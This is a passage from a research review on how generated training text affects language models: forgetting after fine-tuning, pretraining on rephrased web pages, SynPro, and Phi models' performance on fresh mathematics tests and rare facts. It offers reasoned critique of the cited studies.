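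They studied the cause in a much smaller network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The network answered by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the starting network gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. After training, two networks could both put all their probability on even digits, and so be fully correct, yet differ greatly in how far they have moved from the starting probabilities.

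| Network | "4" | "8" | Odd digits | KL( new ‖ starting ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original balance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Learns to answer "8" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less, because it samples answers the model already gives and makes the correct ones more probable. SFT moves the model towards whatever answers the training set contains, even if the model was initially unlikely to give them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof measures closeness by the KL divergence in the direction shown in the table, which is the reverse of the direction used in their forgetting measure.

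The network had also learned to recognise clothing. Distance from the starting model explained 96 percent of the variation in how much of that skill it lost (R² = 0.96), compared with 34 to 58 percent for various measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, distance explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

Other experiments support the idea that the choice of answers matters more than the training method. SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the digit labels were chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. In chemistry, a method that repeatedly sampled the model's current answers and trained on only the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO.

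If this explanation is right, synthetic text harms unfamiliar skills when it pulls the model far from its usual answers, and human text can do the same. That would fit the experiments where training on the model's own correct answers did less damage than training on human ones, and others where leaving out unlikely tokens prevented most of the damage.

But sampling from the model itself is not enough. SDPO trains on the student's own attempts, but Adhinarta and colleagues note that the advantage of small changes is lost when the teacher is far from the student. Wang and colleagues found that SDPO changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did. They also trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, SDPO raised the competition mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4 in the first stage, but the score had fallen to 34.4 by the end. The tool-use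 score fell from 48.9 before any training to 9.9 at the end. The model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

A developer who has no suitable OOD test could use distance as a warning, but it cannot replace a test. It left 29 percent of the variation in the language models unexplained, and a single number cannot show which skills have worsened. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old ones, and they have not tested the relationship on the largest models.

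## Evidence from pretraining and from released models

Most of the experiments above train a finished model a little further, but developers also use generated text in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from billions of words. In controlled pretraining experiments, human text rewritten by a model mostly did no harm, or helped, when researchers mixed it with more human text. Text that a model wrote more freely did worse. Some released models trained heavily on generated text are weak on rare facts, but they differ from other models in too many ways to show that generated text is the cause.

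### Rewritten web pages and generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch. The models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, and each read between 1 billion and 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, which they left unfiltered. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated three kinds of text:

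- articles, which restate a web page in the style of Wikipedia
- questions and answers, which cover the content of a web page
- textbook chapters on themes taken from a web page

Generated text made up none, a third, two thirds or all of the training data. The total amount of data stayed the same, so generated text replaced web text.

Kang and colleagues scored the models by their loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity), averaged over 15 collections of English text, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and books. The table compares 1-billion-parameter models with the same model trained on web text alone.

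| Generated text | All of the data | Two thirds | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | No significant gain | Better | Better |
| Questions and answers | No significant gain | Better | Better |
| Textbook chapters | Clearly worse | Worse | Worse at first, better after about 20 billion tokens |

At larger data budgets, models trained on a mix with one third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search over mixing ratios, Kang and colleagues put the best share of rephrased articles at about 30 percent, but they list no ratios between 20 and 50 percent for that search, so the exact figure is uncertain. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5 percent in small runs and grew with scale.

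A larger generator did not always produce better training text. Rephrased text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion one, and the articles it generated gave consistently worse results.

Kang and colleagues consider the textbook losses largely consistent with theories of model collapse, but the timing fits those theories poorly. In *A Tale of Tails*, incomplete data works as well as complete data at first and falls behind later, whereas the mix containing one-third textbook chapters started behind web text and later overtook it. A mismatch between textbook style and the test documents might explain the early losses better than missing rare cases, but the experiment did not test this.

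The gains from rephrased text may not conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*, which found lasting harm from as little as 1 percent synthetic data, because the baselines differ. *Strong Model Collapse* compares synthetic data with real data that follows the same rule as the test. Raw web pages are a lower standard because they contain menus, broken formatting and other clutter. A model may gain more from cleaner text than it loses through the generator's mistakes and omissions. Kang and colleagues liken the rewriting to aggressive filtering. Training a control model on well-filtered web text would show how much of the gain comes from cleaning alone.

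This study is good evidence against a general decline after one round of pretraining on rephrased text. It is weaker evidence about rare or unfamiliar inputs, because an average over 15 collections can hide a decline on one of them. Kang and colleagues also did not test whether the models answered questions correctly.

Their forecasts for larger models also need caution, because they extrapolated from models of at most 3 billion parameters to models of 400 billion. In these forecasts, models trained only on rephrased text fall behind those trained on web text as size increases, and the advantage of making textbook chapters a third of the training data seems to shrink.

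### Why rewriting can keep rare details

A generator that rewrites a page receives the page's rare details as input. One page in the study by Kang and colleagues advertised a cooling part for the Porsche 911. The rewritten article kept the model years the part fitted, 1978 to 1989, and the claim that it had 100 percent more cooling area than the original part. To produce a textbook, the generator turned a page into an outline of ten chapters, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. Any detail missing from the outline had to come from what the generator had learned in training, which is least reliable on rare subjects.

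Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens also do less damage to a rewrite than to free writing. Suppose "930", another name for one version of the car, has a probability of 0.001 when a generator writes freely about sports cars and 0.9 when it rewrites that page. Kang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which would keep "930" in the rewrite but probably discard it in the free writing, because the page makes a token that is rare on the web likely in context.

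Rewriting also draws on more sources for the same amount of text. A rewritten page averaged about 550 tokens, while a textbook generated from a single page ran to about 5,000, so rewriting covers about nine times as many source pages.

These advantages depend on the generator staying close to the source text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measured how closely a model with about 1 billion parameters did so when rephrasing. They sorted 500 human-written texts into eight groups by meaning and checked whether each rephrased version stayed in its original's group. With an ordinary prompt, 42.2 percent did. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness for training, 99.2 percent did.

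A similar difference appeared when the model turned documents into other formats, such as questions and answers. A judge model rated 34.8 percent of the outputs as faithful before this training and 96.1 percent after it. The same judge supplied the reward during training, so the second figure is probably too high. In a separate check on names, the share of outputs that passed an 80 percent threshold rose less, from 62 to 76 percent.

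Even the faithful rewrites were somewhat more predictable than the human originals, so they still lacked some variety. But more variety does not always make better training text. In the study by Kang and colleagues, web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the test documents, yet mixtures with rephrased text gave lower loss.

### Getting more out of a small amount of human text

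Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, is meant for developers who have run short of human text. It uses a generator to rewrite that text and adds the new versions to the originals. Whenever the model stops improving, SynPro retrains the generator to favour text the model has yet to learn from, then produces another batch.

One experiment used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.2 billion tokens of human text, a tenth of the amount usually recommended for a model that size. The control was trained on the same human text repeatedly until it stopped improving. The table shows perplexity, calculated from the reported losses, where lower is better.

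| Training | Familiar web text (DCLM) | Other web text (C4) | Mixed sources (the Pile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, repeated | 17.4 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| Human text and SynPro | 16.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |

Perplexity fell by 8 percent on familiar text and by 11 and 14 percent on the two unfamiliar collections, so the model improved more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The gain also does not seem to depend on knowledge from another generator. In a smaller experiment, Yu and Xiong built the generator from the model they had pretrained on repeated human text. Training on its output closed 68 percent of the gap in average test scores between models trained on repeated and fresh human text, compared with 79 percent for the usual generator. However, other models still judged the quality and faithfulness of its output.

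Repeated text is a weak control because a model learns less each time it trains on the same documents. Yu and Xiong also trained models on fresh human text, using the same total number of tokens as for the SynPro models. They call this comparison unequal because SynPro had far less human text. The table gives accuracy on five of their nine tests and the average over all nine.

| Test | 1.1B, fresh human text | 1.1B, SynPro | 2B, fresh human text | 2B, SynPro |
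|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings of everyday passages) | 52.6 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 53.9 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 71.0 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 71.1 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 55.6 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 57.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.6 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| Average of nine tests | 55.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

SynPro started with little human text, yet it matched or beat fresh human text on average. It scored lower than fresh text on HellaSwag and PIQA, however, in all five of Yu and Xiong's settings, which covered three model sizes and different amounts of human text. One possible reason is that new human documents describe everyday situations that rewriting a small collection can't supply.

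The gains on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge may partly reflect practice with the question-and-answer format, since many of the generated texts use it. Yu and Xiong do not give perplexities for the models trained on fresh text, so it is unclear whether SynPro would also match those models on unfamiliar documents.

### Perplexity and transfer can disagree

A model can get worse at predicting human text and still do better after later fine-tuning. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained GPT-2 further on text generated by an unchanged copy of GPT-2. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 26.6 on text like GPT-2's original training data. On two other collections, it rose from 29.8 to 31.2 and from 35.1 to 37.7. They then fine-tuned the model on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Its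 average score was 76.0, compared with 73.9 for GPT-2 without the extra training.

CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, accounts for about 1.8 points of that 2.1-point rise in the average. The CoLA score rose by 12.5 points, but the size of this gain is uncertain because scores without the extra training had a standard deviation of 9.5 across three runs. Su and colleagues also trained a generator to produce more useful text. Its text helped about as much as the same number of real tokens, which suggests that the benefit came from additional training and not from anything special about generated text.

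### A fine-tuning study that found large losses

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* that up to 20 percent synthetic data is safe and that losses grow quickly above 30 percent. They studied open Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper discusses model training in general, but its experiments concern fine-tuning, not pretraining.

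For each task, they fine-tuned a model on human examples and had it write new ones. They then replaced part of the human data with these examples and fine-tuned again. The table gives their results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Human data only | 20% synthetic | 30% synthetic | 50% synthetic | Relative loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 22% |
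| Mathematics | 24.1 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 20% |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 | 13% |
| Common sense | 58.3 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 | 5% |

Du and colleagues deliberately did not filter the generated examples, so the model learned from its own mistakes. It solved only 24 percent of the mathematics problems on the test. If it was right equally often on the problems it wrote, about 23 percent of the training set had wrong answers when 30 percent of the set was synthetic. The lower the model's starting score on a task, the more that score fell. Du and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the kind of reasoning each task needs, but the share of wrong answers is a simpler explanation.

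The design also replaces human examples with synthetic ones, so at 50 percent synthetic data the model trains on half as many human examples as the control. That reduction alone could cause some of the loss. A second control, trained only on the smaller human set, would separate the two effects.

Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. With 30 percent synthetic data, the mathematics score after one round is 19.3 in one place and 23.8 in another. The higher score supports one of the paper's main claims, that a model becomes overconfident before its accuracy falls, because accuracy had barely changed when overconfidence rose, but with the lower score both got worse together. The paper's formula for a safe share of synthetic data gives about 16 percent for the largest model, while the text gives 27 percent. Because of these contradictions, neither the 20 percent limit nor the 30 percent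 threshold is a reliable guide for other training.

The study also tested the models only on the tasks they had trained on, so all its losses are on familiar questions.

Its results probably differ from those of the pretraining studies more because of the quality of the synthetic text and what that text replaced than because of the percentage of synthetic data.

| Study | How the generator worked | What the generated text replaced | Unfamiliar tests |
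|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Rewrote web pages, or wrote chapters from outlines | Unfiltered web text | 15 collections, averaged |
| Yu and Xiong | Rewrote human text, with rewards for faithfulness | Further repetition of the same text | Two collections and several question sets |
| Du and colleagues | Wrote new examples, with no check on the answers | Human examples for the task | None |

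A 30 percent share of synthetic data can therefore help when it replaces cluttered web pages with clean versions of them, and do harm when it replaces correct solutions with mostly wrong ones.

### Fresh mathematics tests

Released models are another source of evidence, though much of it is now old. The best-known examples are Microsoft's Phi models, a family of small models trained on large amounts of generated text. Critics suspected that the models scored well partly because they had already seen the test questions.

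Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this by building GSM1k, the fresh counterpart to GSM8K. They showed people examples from GSM8K and asked them to write new problems of similar difficulty. They also compared how often people solved the problems in each set and how many steps the solutions took. In one check, annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.83 percent of 1,205 attempts, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

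Many models did worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues name the Phi and Mistral families among them. This is weak evidence of losses on unfamiliar inputs, because a drop on GSM1k suggests that a model memorised questions or that its training fitted GSM8K too closely.

Generated text could still have contributed. A generator whose training data included GSM8K may write close copies of its problems, and a model trained on those copies would in effect have trained on the test. But Mistral's models are not known for relying on generated text, as Phi's are, so this may not explain the results for both families.

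Microsoft tested a later model, Phi-4, on competition problems that did not exist when it collected the training data. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and its training included generated text throughout. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the test used all 78 distinct questions from the November 2024 AMC contests, which are American school mathematics competitions. The developers ran the test only after choosing the settings for their final candidate models, so they could not have tuned the model to it. Microsoft (2025) reports that Phi-4 did better than much larger models, including Google's Gemini Pro 1.5.

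This is strong evidence that Phi-4's mathematical ability was more than memorised answers. It is not an OOD test, though, since AMC questions follow a familiar format and past exams are easy to find online. For a later Microsoft reasoning model, the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) similarly used AIME 2025, which came out after the training data was final, and averaged accuracy over 50 runs to reduce the effect of chance. AIME 2025 is also a new exam in a familiar competition, so it is not an OOD test either.

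### Rare facts

Tests of factual knowledge come closer to measuring the tail, because many facts appear in only a few documents. While developing Phi-4, Microsoft trained trial models with 13 billion parameters mostly on generated text. Graphcore Research's *Phi-4 Technical Report*, a summary of Microsoft's paper, compares their scores with those of the earlier Phi-3, which was trained on much more web text.

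| Model | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | Programming | MATH | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial model, synthetic text | +4.0 | +5.0 | +4.9 | −14.8 |
| Trial model, synthetic text and rewritten web pages | +4.1 | +7.6 | +8.1 | −7.7 |
| Phi-4 | +10.3 | +6.8 | +8.9 | −0.7 |

The first trial model improved on academic questions, programming and mathematics but lost almost 15 points on trivia. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed the loss. Including rewritten web pages in the training data roughly halved the loss, which fits the explanation that rewriting keeps details that freely written text leaves out. Phi-4 itself, whose training data also included selected web text, lost less than 1 point on trivia.

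These trials are more informative than a comparison of models from different companies, but Phi-3 does not isolate the effect of synthetic data. A textbook written by people would also contain few answers to trivia questions, so the loss may come from choosing lessons over general web pages, regardless of who wrote the lessons. To test this, Microsoft would have had to train another model on human-written textbooks.

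Phi-4 also does poorly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It beat Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on graduate-level science and competition mathematics but scored lower on SimpleQA. Llama has five times as many parameters, which gives it more room to store facts. Phi-4's later training also taught it to decline many questions it would have answered wrongly. Graphcore Research notes that this reduced false answers on SimpleQA. A model that declines more often can also give fewer correct answers, so its score depends on how often it declines as well as on what it knows.

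Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of generated text, because the models also differ in size, in the human text their developers selected, in later training and in how much of the test they had already seen. A better experiment would pretrain two models of the same size on the same number of tokens and the same range of subjects, one on human text and the other on generated text. Testing both on new questions of a familiar kind, rare facts and new kinds of task would show whether generated text had weakened the model on unfamiliar inputs while its score on familiar ones held.
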